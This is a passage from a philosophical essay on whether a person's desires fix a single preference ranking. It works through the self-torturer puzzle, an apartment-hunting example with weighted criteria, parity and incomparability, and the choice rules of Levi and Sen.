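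For the epistemic reading to be right, some fact about the self-torturer must fix the boundary. Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy that might seem to supply one. The self-torturer tries the settings in various orders and describes how each feels. If she calls one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next one 96 percent of the time, that is evidence that the second hurts more. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may care only about how she feels now. Even if she does care about the difference, her reports measure her pain, not how much money the extra pain is worth to her. A single best setting requires an equally fine fact about that trade-off. It is hard to see what in her psychology would provide it, so the indeterminist reading seems more plausible here, though nothing rules out the epistemic one.

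The usual solutions to the puzzle also allow more than one stopping point. White (2017) describes the most common one, in which the person in the puzzle adopts a reasonable plan about when to stop and sticks to it. If the plan helps determine where she should stop, her desires for money and comfort don't determine it alone. Tenenbaum and Raffman add that if she plans to stop at 25 but stops at 26, and 26 is still acceptable, it is hard to say what she did wrong. White considers both the planning solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's approach incomplete.

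Their account also creates a difficulty for Thoma. They deny that an agent with vague projects can derive a preference order by weighting her ends, citing the case of Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems reasonable for him to accept, however bad his pain already is. Yet he should refuse according to any transitive ranking that turns downwards at his level of pain. This objection applies equally to all such rankings, so it suggests that none is correct, rather than that several are. Thoma acknowledges the doubt, since a preference for stopping at one particular setting seems to express the self-torturer's desires poorly. But her argument from vagueness survives if it is put comparatively. If every transitive ranking distorts the desires a little at the point where it turns, rankings that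 turn at neighbouring settings distort them about equally.

### No privileged way to combine desires

Thoma's second argument doesn't need imperceptible differences, and it applies directly to the apartments:

1. The apartment hunter's desires order the apartments by each feature, and some of her desires are stronger than others.
2. To rank whole apartments, she needs a method for combining this information.
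3. Different methods can produce different rankings from the same information.
4. Her desires don't single out one method as correct.
5. So several rankings can express her desires equally well.

Specialists in decisions with several criteria use rival methods. Suppose size weighs 0.2, the view 0.35 and the commute 0.45. A weighted sum gives A 1.25, B 0.9 and C 0.85, so the ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C. A weighted product raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Because a score of zero would reduce the whole product to zero, she first adds 1 to every score, which would not change the order under the weighted sum. A then gets 2.09, C 1.70 and B 1.69, so the ranking becomes A ≻ C ≻ B. In goal programming, she sets a target for each feature and minimizes the weighted shortfalls. If her target is a score of at least 1 on every feature, A falls short only on size, C only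 on the view and B only on the commute. Their weighted shortfalls are 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45, which again gives A ≻ C ≻ B.

But these methods make different assumptions about what she wants. The weighted sum assumes that a one-step improvement in the view is always worth the same amount of commute. With the product, an improvement in a feature counts for more when she has little of that feature. With targets, improvements beyond "good enough" don't count at all. If she gains nothing from a view that is better than fair, the method with targets describes her more accurately than the sum does. Thoma also notes that specialists typically assume their client already has transitive preferences, and design their methods to predict her choice or help her make it. They may disagree about which method to use only because their clients differ. The difficulty of weighing desires also doesn't show that there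 is no answer, since many difficult problems have exactly one.

The existence of rival methods is therefore weak evidence against uniqueness. An agent's desires might determine both the method and the weights, most obviously through their strength. Thoma accepts that desires come in degrees and that the degrees should matter. If each desire has a definite strength on a common scale, the strengths may fix the weights, and uniqueness may be true.

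Tenenbaum opposes this use of strength in *Rational Powers in Action IV*, a post about his book on rationality. He describes a person who lives for singing, discovers marathon running, and finds that she cannot pursue both without limit. In his theory, rationality requires her to give up or modify at least one of these ends but doesn't tell her how. He claims that appeals to the strength of her desires collapse into "normative hedonism", a view about what is valuable rather than how to pursue one's ends. A clearer reason for doubt comes from his example of a football fan who notices during a tense moment in a match that his child needs him. The fan goes to the child because he has a standing aim of putting the child first, not because that desire is stronger at that moment. So the intensity of a desire need not match the weight it has in his choices.

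A defender of uniqueness could use "strength" to mean that weight. Strengths would then fix weights by definition, and the disagreement would be about whether strengths have exact values. For the apartment hunter's ranking to be unique, some fact would have to make the view weigh 0.34 rather than 0.32, because that difference alone reverses B and C. Standing priorities like the fan's can establish that the commute comes first, but Tenenbaum observes that people often haven't formed such priorities, or haven't formed them finely enough to decide between competing ends.

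So the second argument still stands, but as a narrower claim about imprecise weights. Tenenbaum's theory only partly supports it, because the singer changes her ends when she resolves her conflict. Two people who resolve it differently then have different ends, rather than two rankings of the same ends.

### Different answers on different days

Thoma also imagines that someone presses the self-torturer, who names 300 as the last acceptable setting, to settle on a transitive ranking. The next day the self-torturer faces the same request. She has forgotten her answer and isn't trying to reproduce it, and her desires for money and comfort haven't changed. Thoma thinks the self-torturer is unlikely to name the same setting again. Suppose she says 310. If both answers do justice to her desires, then those desires permit both rankings.

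An obvious reply is that one or both of the answers may be wrong. Someone who guesses the number of coins in a jar on two different days will probably give two different numbers, even though the number of coins hasn't changed. Thoma, who still held in a 2024 article that people can misjudge their own desires, cannot easily dismiss this reply. The argument therefore has to assume that neither answer is wrong, which a defender of uniqueness denies.

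The two cases differ somewhat. Counting the coins would show which guess was closer, and the diner who chose the *Wurstsalat* withdraws her preference once she learns what is in it. But suppose the self-torturer sees both of her answers, knows everything about the pain and the money, and still finds no reason to reject either. Then nothing she could discover would count as a correction. This makes error a less attractive explanation, but someone who believes in an unknowable boundary will say that she has made an undetectable mistake. The example can distinguish ordinary oversights from variation that persists on reflection, but it can't refute this defence, so it adds little to the argument from vagueness.

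### Charity towards people whose choices shift

The fourth argument starts from the observation that people's choices between options with several features often depend on how the options are presented. For instance, people are more likely to choose an option if adding another makes it look like a compromise. Thoma considers three explanations: people are irrational, their underlying desires change with the presentation, or their desires permit several rankings and each presentation prompts a different one. She finds it implausible that desires change so easily and for so little reason. Calling the pattern irrational would condemn a very common way of choosing. The most charitable explanation is therefore that people's desires permit several rankings.

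Common behaviour can still be mistaken, and the charitable explanation is incomplete. Even if a person's desires permit her to rank either A or C first, that doesn't explain why a new option should move her towards the one in the middle. Some psychological process must cause the shift in that direction, and it could just as well be a bias that makes her misjudge her desires.

Thoma's explanation also doesn't justify every shift in preference. Suppose the apartment hunter's commute matters most to her. If a new presentation leads her to prefer C to A, her ranking is still permitted, but if it leads her to prefer B to A, she has made a mistake. No permitted ranking puts A with a useless $25 fee above A without it, however the agency words the offer. An interpreter must know which comparisons her desires leave open before deciding which shifts to read charitably. The argument therefore succeeds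 only where vagueness or imprecise weights have already made it plausible that several rankings fit the same desires.

### Whether non-uniqueness is coherent

Thoma was more cautious in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2018). She suggested that a tempted person's desires might permit both their earlier ranking and their ranking while tempted. But she called this a special case that would fit only some real temptations, "if non-uniqueness is even a coherent possibility".

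She doesn't explain what the incoherence might be, but her own account of preference suggests an answer. Suppose one permitted ranking puts A above C and another puts C above A. If preferring A to C means judging that A serves one's desires better, the two rankings cannot both be correct.

The contradiction disappears if a ranking can be permissible even if it isn't accurate about every pair. Any flat map of the earth distorts something, and two maps may be equally faithful overall but differ in which of two countries they show as larger. Similarly, a ranking may express a person's desires as well as any other does, even though her desires don't favour each outcome over the ones below it. On this account, though, some of her preferences are not judgements about her desires. She can be wrong to prefer B to A, because her desires settle that comparison, but they don't fully settle the one between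 A and C, so she is partly deciding for herself when she ranks A above C.

Thoma compares the issue to a debate about evidence and belief. Some philosophers hold that a body of evidence permits exactly one degree of belief in any claim, while others think the same evidence could permit one person to be 60 percent confident of rain and another 70 percent. Roger White, who defended the first view, uniqueness, in 2005, objected that the permissive view makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits either of two conclusions, reasoning from it seems no better a guide to the truth than taking a pill that produces one of them at random.

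This objection has less force against permitting several rankings. It will either rain or not, so a forecast can be closer to the truth or further from it, whatever the evidence permits. On the desire-based view, a person's ranking of apartments has to fit only her desires. If those leave the order of A and C open, there is nothing further for her to get wrong. Someone who thinks that every desire has an exact but hidden strength will reply that there is always a further fact for her to get wrong, as there is for the forecaster.

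## Several permitted rankings compared with indifference, incomplete preference and self-ignorance

When the apartment hunter hesitates between A and C, her hesitation alone doesn't show that her desires leave the matter open. She could be in any of four states:

- She is indifferent. She has compared the two apartments and they come out level.
- Her preferences are incomplete. She neither prefers one apartment to the other nor is indifferent.
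- Her desires permit several complete rankings, some with A above C and others with C above A.
- Her desires permit only one ranking, and she does not know where it places A and C.

Indifference and incompleteness are states of an agent's preferences, while non-uniqueness and self-ignorance concern how her desires relate to the rankings she might adopt, so these conditions can overlap. If her desires permit several rankings and she adopts one of them, her preferences are complete and she has no reason to hesitate. If she forms only the preferences that all the permitted rankings share, her preferences are incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory*, many philosophers see nothing irrational in such gaps. They think rationality constrains the judgements an agent holds but doesn't require her to hold one on every question.

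Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, distinguishes indifference from a missing preference. An indifferent person is equally ready to take either option and chooses without trouble. Someone who lacks a preference sees reasons on each side that she has not balanced, and if she has to choose, she does so without resolving the conflict. The philosopher John Broome objected that whatever a person does, something in her must have disposed her to do it. Rabinowicz replies that the relevant disposition is to make a deliberate, reasoned choice, and she can lack that even though she chooses something.

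### The small-improvement test

Philosophers often test for indifference by making one option slightly better. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) traces the test to Ronald de Sousa, who used it in 1974 against the assumption that preferences are complete. In Ruth Chang's version, a person judges a career as a clarinettist neither better nor worse than a career as a lawyer. Ten dollars more in salary would improve the musical career but doesn't seem to make it better than the legal one. So the two careers were not equally good, because any improvement to one of two equally good careers would make it better than the other.

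Suppose the rental agency takes $25 off the rent for A, and call the cheaper apartment A+. The argument then runs as follows:

1. She prefers neither A nor C to the other.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to C.
4. If she were indifferent between A and C, transitivity would require her to prefer A+ to C.
5. So, if her preferences are transitive, she is not indifferent between A and C.

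The weights used earlier show why a small improvement may not settle how A and C rank when her desires permit several rankings. A's total exceeds C's by 1 − 3s, where s is the weight of size. Suppose her desires settle only that s lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A's lead then ranges from 0.4 down to −0.2. If the $25 rent cut adds 0.05 to A's total, the range becomes 0.45 to −0.15, and some permitted rankings still put C first. If further cuts count at the same rate, the agency must take more than $100 off the rent before every permitted ranking puts A above C, whereas one dollar would be enough if A and C were exactly level.

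But self-ignorance produces the same hesitation. Suppose s is exactly 0.37 and she knows only that it lies between 0.2 and 0.4. C leads A by 0.11 and A+ by 0.06, but she can't tell, so she hesitates both times. The test can also miss a tie. If s is exactly 1/3, her desires favour A and C equally and favour A+ over C, yet she may still hesitate over A+. Her hesitation is evidence for the third step, that she really has no preference for A+, but doesn't prove it.

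*The small improvement argument* (2008) raises a similar problem. If "better than" and "equally as good as" are vague, it may be indeterminate which of them applies to the two careers, and the test cannot distinguish this from a case where none does.

### Keeping only the agreed comparisons

Any set of complete rankings determines a further order, which places x at least as high as y exactly when every ranking in the set does. This order is transitive because each ranking in the set is. It is incomplete if some rankings put x above y and others put y above x. When the commute mattered most, the apartment hunter's desires permitted the strict rankings A ≻ C ≻ B, A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B. These all put A above B but differ on how C compares with each, so the resulting order ranks A above B and leaves C unranked relative to either.

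A single utility function cannot represent an incomplete preference order, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that a theory without full comparability would need a utility with many dimensions. A multi-utility representation represents the order with a set of functions. The agent weakly prefers x to y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y.

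Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that such sets exist for preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The preferences can be incomplete, but they must be transitive and continuous, and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportions must not change their order. The agent then weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high on every function in the set. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that purely ordinal representations, which don't rely on lotteries, require little of the preferences unless the set of functions has to be finite.

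If the functions don't have to be continuous, the proof is short. For each outcome z, define a function that gives an outcome 1 if the agent weakly prefers it to z, and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose she weakly prefers x to y. By transitivity, she also weakly prefers x to everything to which she weakly prefers y, so no function gives x less than y. If she does not weakly prefer x to y, the function for y gives y a 1 and x a 0. For the order that puts A above B and leaves C unranked, the functions are:

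| | Function for A | Function for B | Function for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Apartment B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Apartment C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every function gives A at least as high a value as B, and the functions order the other two pairs differently, as they should. But the functions for B and C rate A and B as equal, although her desires put A above B. The functions together represent her preferences, but neither of these two is a ranking that her desires permit. Similarly, Evren (2014), in *Scalarization methods and expected multi-utility representations*, points out that the theorem for lotteries typically delivers some functions that do not respect strict preferences, and identifies a class of preferences for which every function can respect them. So the theorems show that a set of functions can describe incomplete preferences, but not that someone with such preferences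 has several rankings open to her.

Reducing a set of rankings to the comparisons they share also loses information. Suppose her desires permit only two rankings, A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A. These disagree about every pair of options, so they share no comparisons. If her desires instead permit all six strict orders, those share none either. But B comes first in two of the six orders and in neither of the original two rankings. Also, anyone who follows one of the original two and prefers A to B must prefer B to C, whereas someone who follows one of the six can prefer both A and C to B.

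A pair like this can arise naturally. Suppose that in another town she cares only about size and commute. Apartment A is small and close to work, C is large and far away, and B is exactly halfway between them on both. If the commute has weight c and size has weight 1 − c, the totals are 2c for A, 1 for B and 2 − 2c for C. The ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C when c is above 1/2 and C ≻ B ≻ A when c is below 1/2, and all three tie when c is exactly 1/2. B never comes first on its own, which someone who knew only the agreed comparisons would not know.

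### Parity and fitting preferences

Chang has proposed that options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation parity, and one of her examples is the artistic excellence of Mozart and Michelangelo. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors that starts with one clearly worse than both and ends with Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last in a single respect. The first sculptor is comparable with Mozart. One such improvement should not make a sculptor incomparable with him, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Rabinowicz notes that this reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap if comparability is vague.

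Rabinowicz accepts that parity is possible and explains it in terms of preferences, building on a suggestion by Joshua Gert. One thing is better than another if rationality requires anyone familiar with both to prefer it. Two things are equally good if rationality requires indifference. They are on a par if rationality permits preferring either one. They are incomparable if rationality permits neither a preference between them nor indifference.

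Gert represented each option by a range of permissible strengths of preference. On his rule, one option is better than another if and only if its lowest strength exceeds the other's highest. Rabinowicz tests the rule with a trip to Australia and a trip to South Africa, either of which may come with a $100 bonus. The bonus improves each trip, but neither trip with the bonus is better than the other without it. Suppose the range for plain Australia reaches at least as high as the range for plain South Africa. Since the bonus improves the Australia trip, the range for Australia with the bonus must start above the top of both ranges. The rule then makes Australia with the bonus better than plain South Africa, contrary to the example. If South Africa's range reaches higher, the same reasoning makes South Africa with the bonus better than plain Australia.

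The ranges fail because they treat attitudes to different options as independent. A traveller may like the idea of Australia a little or a lot, but in either case she should prefer Australia plus $100 to Australia alone. Rabinowicz captures such links by considering preference orders over all the options. One option is better than another if it is preferred in every permissible order, and two are on a par if each is preferred to the other in some permissible order.

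Rabinowicz also lets the permissible orders contain gaps, so there are four possible attitudes to a pair: preferring the first, preferring the second, indifference, and no attitude. Rationality may permit any combination of one or more of these, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible relations. Parity covers the four combinations that include both preferences. Some of the fifteen may have no real instances. Those that permit both preferences but not indifference might seem to be examples, but David Braddon-Mitchell suggested to Rabinowicz that one may reasonably prefer analytic philosophy to continental philosophy, or the reverse, but not be indifferent between them.

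In 2012 Rabinowicz revised the account so that to prefer x to y is to favour x more than y, where favouring is an attitude that has a single object and comes in degrees. Permissible assignments of degrees then replace permissible orders as the starting point, and they generate those orders. This helps with a weakness that Rabinowicz had conceded in 2008. On the earlier account, betterness is transitive only because permissible preferences are, but the transitivity of preference seems less certain than that of betterness. If preferring means favouring more, preferences are transitive because the degrees are ordered.

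Rabinowicz asks which preferences are fitting given what the options are like, and the answer doesn't depend on the desires of the person comparing them. On the desire-based view, the permitted rankings do depend on a person's desires, so all of one person's permitted rankings can put A above B while all of someone else's put B above A. Rabinowicz's formal framework can still be used. If the weight of size can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4, A and C are on a par for the apartment hunter. She may prefer either, or be indifferent, because a weight of exactly 1/3 produces a tie. If all her permitted rankings are complete, only the seven relations without gaps can arise.

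Another part of Rabinowicz's account is harder to transfer to Thoma's. Chang modelled parity with a set of legitimate evaluations, some of which rank x higher and others y. Rabinowicz objects that if x and y are on a par, an evaluation of x as better is incorrect, so it is unclear how it could be legitimate. His own account avoids this problem because the opposing attitudes are preferences, which he understands as dispositions to choose rather than judgements of betterness. Thoma treats preferences as judgements, so her account faces the same objection as Chang's and needs the reply suggested earlier, that ranking A above C is partly a decision.

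### The case for comparability

Some philosophers deny that there are any gaps to explain. Dorr and colleagues defend a principle they call Comparability, which says that if two things can be assessed for a quality at all, one has at least as much of it as the other. They apply it to every genuine comparative, such as "better" or "more beautiful". If they are right, the clarinettist's career is better than the lawyer's, worse or equally good, and at least one premise of the small-improvement argument is false, even if nobody can tell which.

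Broome argued in 1997 that incomparability is incompatible with vagueness. His argument can be illustrated with a series of versions of A, each with a slightly lower rent than the last, that runs from clearly worse than C to clearly better. If the versions in the middle are incomparable with C, the upper edge of this zone should be vague. So for some version near that edge, C is not better than the version, but it is not determinately false that the version is better than C. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that in such a case the version is better than C. The principle therefore rules out borderline versions and makes the edge sharp, which is hard to believe. Broome concluded that the middle versions are cases of vagueness, not incomparability.

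Dorr and colleagues agree that nothing is incomparable but reject this argument, because the collapsing principle has a counterexample. In it, sculptors are halfway through soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some but not all of the crown, which is certainly not the case.

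Dorr and colleagues' own argument for Comparability starts from inferences that sound valid, such as "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's." If the two papers could be incomparable, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Similar inferences sound just as valid with "admire" and "dance beautifully", and even with invented adjectives. Dorr and colleagues think the best explanation of why these inferences sound valid is that Comparability is true.

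An opponent could say that people who use comparatives assume that the things they compare are comparable. But such an assumption usually remains when the sentence is negated. Someone who says "A is not better than C" would then also assume that A and C are comparable, yet the opponent needs that sentence to describe a gap.

A more promising response is to accept the claim about ordinary language but deny that it settles the question about rankings. Dorr and colleagues allow that logicians can use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", which leaves many pairs of propositions unranked, but they don't count this as a genuine comparative. "Every permitted ranking places x at least as high as y" describes a relation of the same kind, which can have gaps even if "she wants x at least as much as y" never does. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl work out what Comparability implies for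 preference, degrees of belief and choice. They acknowledge that people who reject those conclusions may treat them as further evidence against Comparability.

Their objection to Rabinowicz has a similar limit. Suppose the weight of size could reach 1/3 but not exceed it. Every permitted ranking would then place A above C or level with it. On Rabinowicz's analysis, A would be at least as good as C, and C would not be at least as good as A, but A would not be better than C, because indifference would be permissible. Dorr and colleagues reply that "A is better than C" simply means that A is at least as good as C and C is not at least as good as A. This counts against an analysis of betterness, but it doesn't affect a claim about which rankings fit the apartment hunter's desires, since that claim can be made without the word "better".

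The remaining possibility is that one ranking is correct but it is vague which one. Comparatives can be vague. Silk, in *Comparative Vagueness*, gives examples where the vagueness comes from how much of a property makes a difference, not from unclear standards or an inability to tell things apart. Only one ranking would then be correct, but several would not be determinately wrong, as with the self-torturer.

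Comparability bears most directly on non-uniqueness when it is applied to the rankings themselves, since "expresses her desires better" is also a comparative. If A ≻ C ≻ B and C ≻ A ≻ B are comparable in this respect, then either one expresses her desires better or they do so equally well. Non-uniqueness requires a tie. The tie need not be a coincidence, even though the rankings are so different and an exact tie between two careers would look like one. Two exam papers with every answer right get the same mark, however different their style. Similarly, if her desires settle only some comparisons, all the rankings that get those comparisons right are equally faithful, because there is nothing else for them to match. A defender of Comparability can therefore accept several permitted rankings, unless the desires contain some finer detail that one ranking matches more closely.

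## What an agent may choose when several rankings are permitted

The apartment hunter has to rent one apartment even if her desires permit several rankings of the three. She could follow any of these rules:

- Adopt one permitted ranking and take the available option it puts first. This is maximization, applied to the preferences she has adopted.
- Take any option that comes first, or joint first, in at least one permitted ranking. The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a rule of this kind in his 1986 book *Hard Choices*, where he held that a rational act must be "admissible" but need not be optimal.
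- Take any option that no other available option beats in every permitted ranking. This adapts a rule of the economist Amartya Sen, usually known as maximality.

Sen's own version concerns incomplete preferences. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen defines a maximal option as one that the agent doesn't judge worse than any other available option, and argues that sound reasoning can stop at a maximal option without finding a best one. *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (Sen 1997) gives a practical reason for choosing this way: people may have to choose before they have finished judging. To apply the rule to permitted rankings, we count one option as worse than another only when every permitted ranking puts it lower.

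Levi's rule always allows the top option in the adopted ranking. Sen's rule allows everything that Levi's does, because an option that comes first in one ranking can't be below another option in all of them. The two rules often agree. Suppose again that the commute matters most to her, so her desires permit A ≻ C ≻ B, A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B, and that she has adopted A ≻ C ≻ B. Maximization requires her to take A. Levi's and Sen's rules both allow her to take A or C, but not B, which is below A in all three rankings.

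### Options that never come first

The two rules give different answers if her desires permit only A ≻ B ≻ C and C ≻ B ≻ A. Levi's rule forbids choosing B because it comes first in neither ranking, but Sen's rule allows it because neither A nor C ranks above B in both.

On the desire-based view, Levi's rule is better supported here. However she weighs her desires, she ranks some other option above B. The ranking C ≻ B ≻ A justifies choosing B over A, and the ranking A ≻ B ≻ C justifies choosing B over C, but neither ranking justifies both choices.

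Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, argues this point with a political example. George wants to stay the course in the Iraq War, Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. Suppose each scores his favourite option 1, the phased withdrawal 0.01 and his least favourite 0. Maximality still allows the phased withdrawal, although each thinks it almost as bad as his least favourite option. Levi thinks this weakens the standards of rational choice too much.

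Levi's rule also has an odd feature, which he acknowledges. With only the two rankings permitted, the apartment hunter may choose B over A alone or over C alone, but she may not choose B when both A and C are available. Many decision theorists think that an option acceptable in each of two sets should also be acceptable in the combined set. But there is a good explanation for the change, which is that the ranking C ≻ B ≻ A supports choosing B only when C is unavailable.

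Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, objects to Sen's rule, maximality, with the case of Sophie, whom a Nazi guard forces to choose which of her two children will live. Neither outcome is worse than the other, so maximality allows either choice. Jitendranath takes this to imply that Sophie has a rationally justified choice, which seems false. A formal argument generalizes the point. Suppose that if choosing from a set isn't hard, and choosing between a new option and the agent's pick from that set isn't hard, then choosing from the enlarged set isn't hard either. At least one of any two options is maximal, so under maximality no choice between two options is hard. Adding options one at a time then never produces a hard choice, so maximality implies that there are no hard choices.

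Anyone who thinks Sophie's choice is hard will already reject this conclusion for pairs of options, so the formal argument adds little to the example. The example counts equally against Levi's rule, which allows Sophie either choice if her desires permit both rankings. Jitendranath sets that rule aside because it uses more mathematical structure. Defenders of either rule can reply that it only identifies the choices that don't go against an agent's desires, and that she can lack a sufficient reason to make such a choice.

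### Mixtures of permitted weights

Levi's rule may allow B after all if her desires also permit compromises between the two rankings. Suppose A ≻ B ≻ C comes from weights of 0.2 for size, 0.4 for the view and 0.4 for the commute, while C ≻ B ≻ A comes from weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Halfway between them, the weights are 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3. The totals are:

| Weights for size, view and commute | A | B | C |
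|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.0 |

B comes first in every mixture that gives each set of weights a share of more than one third, including the midpoint. If every mixture of permitted weights is also permitted, Levi's rule allows all three apartments.

Levi thinks that rationality requires people to permit such mixtures. If two weightings both put one outcome or gamble above another, every mixture of them does too, so a mixture contradicts nothing on which the permitted weightings agree. Levi argues that someone who suspends judgement between two ways of evaluating her options should keep an open mind about the ones in between. Her position differs from that of a detective who knows that one of two suspects is guilty and can ignore everyone else, because the detective's hypotheses are true or false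 and, on Levi's view, the weightings are not.

Mixtures also distinguish good compromises from bad ones. We can rescale each set of totals so that the best option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Levi calls the middle option "second worst" if it scores below 0.5 in both sets. Its score in any mixture is then below 0.5, while one of the other options always scores at least 0.5, so the middle option never comes first. If it scores at least 0.5 in both sets, it comes first or joint first when the two are mixed equally. B scores 0.5 and 0.8, so it is a good compromise.

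Some mixture puts the middle option first exactly when the option's two scores add up to at least 1. Levi's further claim, that this happens whenever the option isn't second worst, is not quite right. An option with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 is not second worst by this definition, but no mixture puts it first.

Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish objected in 1989, on mathematical grounds, that if two people disagree about both probabilities and values, no genuine mixture of their expected utilities can preserve everything they agree on. Levi replies that one should mix the probabilities and the values separately. The objection doesn't affect the apartment hunter, because she knows what each choice would bring.

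A more relevant doubt is about why her desires permit both sets of weights. If they are imprecise about how much size matters, the intermediate weights should fit them as well as the extremes. But suppose she could satisfy her desires either by devoting herself to her job and living nearby, or by filling a large apartment with friends. She might reasonably think that a little of each would satisfy her less than either, in which case her desires permit the two extremes but not the midpoint.

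Mixtures also require weights, not just rankings. Weights of 0.3, 0.34 and 0.36 give A ≻ B ≻ C, and weights of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 give C ≻ B ≻ A. These are the same two rankings as before, but no mixture of these weights puts B first. If her desires determine only the rankings, there is no fact about whether a compromise between them favours B. So the case for mixtures is good when several rankings are permitted because the weights are imprecise, but non-uniqueness alone doesn't establish it.

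### Acting against the ranking one has adopted

Levi's and Sen's rules both allow the apartment hunter to adopt A ≻ C ≻ B and then rent C, which maximization forbids. Thoma argues that she would not be irrational. Applied to the apartments, the argument is:

1. An agent acts rationally if her choice serves her desires.
2. Her desires permit A ≻ C ≻ B and C ≻ A ≻ B equally.
3. She adopts A ≻ C ≻ B, and so prefers A to C.
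4. If she had adopted C ≻ A ≻ B instead, choosing C would have served her desires.
5. Which ranking she adopts makes no difference to what she wants or to what C offers.
6. So choosing C serves her desires even though she prefers A.

If uniqueness held, maximization would be simple to justify, because an agent with correct preferences would fail her desires by acting against those preferences. Thoma concludes that this justification fails without uniqueness. The self-torturer who prefers setting 300 to setting 301 may still choose 301, as long as such choices don't add up to a loss over time. An agent can also follow a ranking she has adopted without making a mistake, because its top option is always one that her desires allow.

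Thoma also considers an agent who holds all the permitted rankings together, as an imprecise preference. Thoma suggests that the most plausible rule for this agent would let her do whatever at least one of the rankings supports. This is close to Levi's rule.

One might object that the purpose of forming a preference is to settle what to do. Nozick wrote in 1993 that the function of preference is to lead to preferential choice. Thoma replies that if this means that a preference is a disposition to choose, it uses "preference" in a different sense, because nobody could then choose against her preference between two options. If it means that people ought to form preferences in order to follow them, it needs a justification, and it amounts to much the same requirement as maximization. If it only describes what people usually do, it doesn't show that they ought to do it.

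The objection is stronger if ranking A above C is partly a decision, as Thoma's view seems to imply when the agent's desires don't settle the matter. Renting C while still ranking A first then looks like failing to carry out a decision. But her desires also permit C ≻ A ≻ B, so she can avoid this by switching to that ranking just before she signs the lease. A requirement that choices match current preferences would therefore still let her rent C, as long as she changed her ranking first.

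Ruth Chang gives a person's own commitments more authority. In a passage that Jitendranath quotes, she describes hard choices as ones in which reasons "run out". On Chang's account, a person facing such a choice can create a new reason to choose an option by committing herself to it. If the apartment hunter commits herself to a life close to her work, the short commute gives her a reason to take A that it didn't give her before. Renting C would then go against that reason.

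Thoma could accept part of this. A serious commitment may well change what someone wants, and if the apartment hunter now also wants to stand by her choice of neighbourhood, her desires may no longer permit ranking C first. But she can prefer A without committing to anything, for example if she ranked the apartments only because the rental agency asked her to. Chang also makes a stronger claim, that the commitment itself supplies the reason, whether or not any desire changes. Anyone who accepts this must reject the first step of the argument, that only desires matter. Even then, maximization would be justified only for people who have committed themselves to what they prefer.

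### A dollar in one of two boxes

The rules are harder to apply when the agent doesn't know what each choice will bring. Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, considers people who have no preference between two items and still have none after either is slightly improved. Suppose the apartment hunter feels this way about A and C. The agency puts the lease for each apartment in a separate box, tossing a fair coin to decide which goes in which. It then adds a dollar to the left box, and she must choose a box without knowing which lease it holds.

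| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | A and $1 | C and $1 |
| Right box | C | A |

A ranking of apartments doesn't determine a ranking of gambles, which also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose her weighted totals measure this, so that the expected utility of a box is the average of the totals for its two possible contents. Then for any permitted utility function u,

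EU(left) − EU(right) = ½[u(A and $1) − u(A)] + ½[u(C and $1) − u(C)]

Both brackets are positive because she would rather have the dollar, so every permitted function gives the left box the higher expected utility. If $25 adds 0.05 to a total, as before, one dollar adds 0.002, and the left box's expected utility is higher by that amount whatever the weights are. Levi's and Sen's rules, applied to expected utilities, both require her to take it.

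Reasoning about each result of the toss separately seems to support a different answer. If the coin landed heads, the left box contains A and a dollar and the right box contains C, and she prefers neither. If it landed tails, the left box contains C and a dollar and the right box contains A, and again she prefers neither. So she can be certain that she does not prefer the contents of the left box to those of the right.

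In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson call the principle behind this reasoning Statewise Maximality. Under this principle, an agent need not disprefer a gamble if it is certain not to give her a worse outcome, by her own preferences, than the alternative. Miriam Schoenfield defended this approach in 2014. One argument for it appeals to what the agent would prefer if she were fully informed. The apartment hunter knows that she would have no preference between the boxes if she could see inside them, and it seems strange that she should be required to have one just because she can't.

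Francis and Gustafsson reject this argument and defend Stochastic Dominance instead. This principle requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she prefers. The left box offers a half chance of A and a half chance of C, each with a dollar, while the right box offers the same chances of A and C without the dollar. If she prefers each outcome with the dollar, the principle requires her to prefer the left box.

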